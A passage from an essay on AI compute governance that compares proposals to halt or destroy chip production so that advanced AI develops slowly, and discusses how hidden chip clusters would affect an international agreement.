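The simplest way to avoid these problems is not to accumulate so many chips. Davidson would first stop the construction of data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved wrong, governments could build more chips later. They would find it much harder to start with Plan A and then persuade owners to scrap what they had built. The main drawback is that his approach would give up some of the safety advantages of large models with readable reasoning. Better software also leaks more easily than better hardware, so secret projects would benefit more.

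The LessWrong commenter who predicted the fall in the stock market would go further and destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories use. He thought that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, so if the agreement collapsed, there would be time to negotiate another.

One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many, whereas under Plan A the legal data centers would be far ahead of it. The commenter answered that hidden chips mostly fail after about five years and would be hard to replace once the factories had gone. He also warned that under Plan A, a government with a secretly built and more capable AI could use it to plan how to move a few percent of the huge legal stock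 of chips out of its rival's reach.
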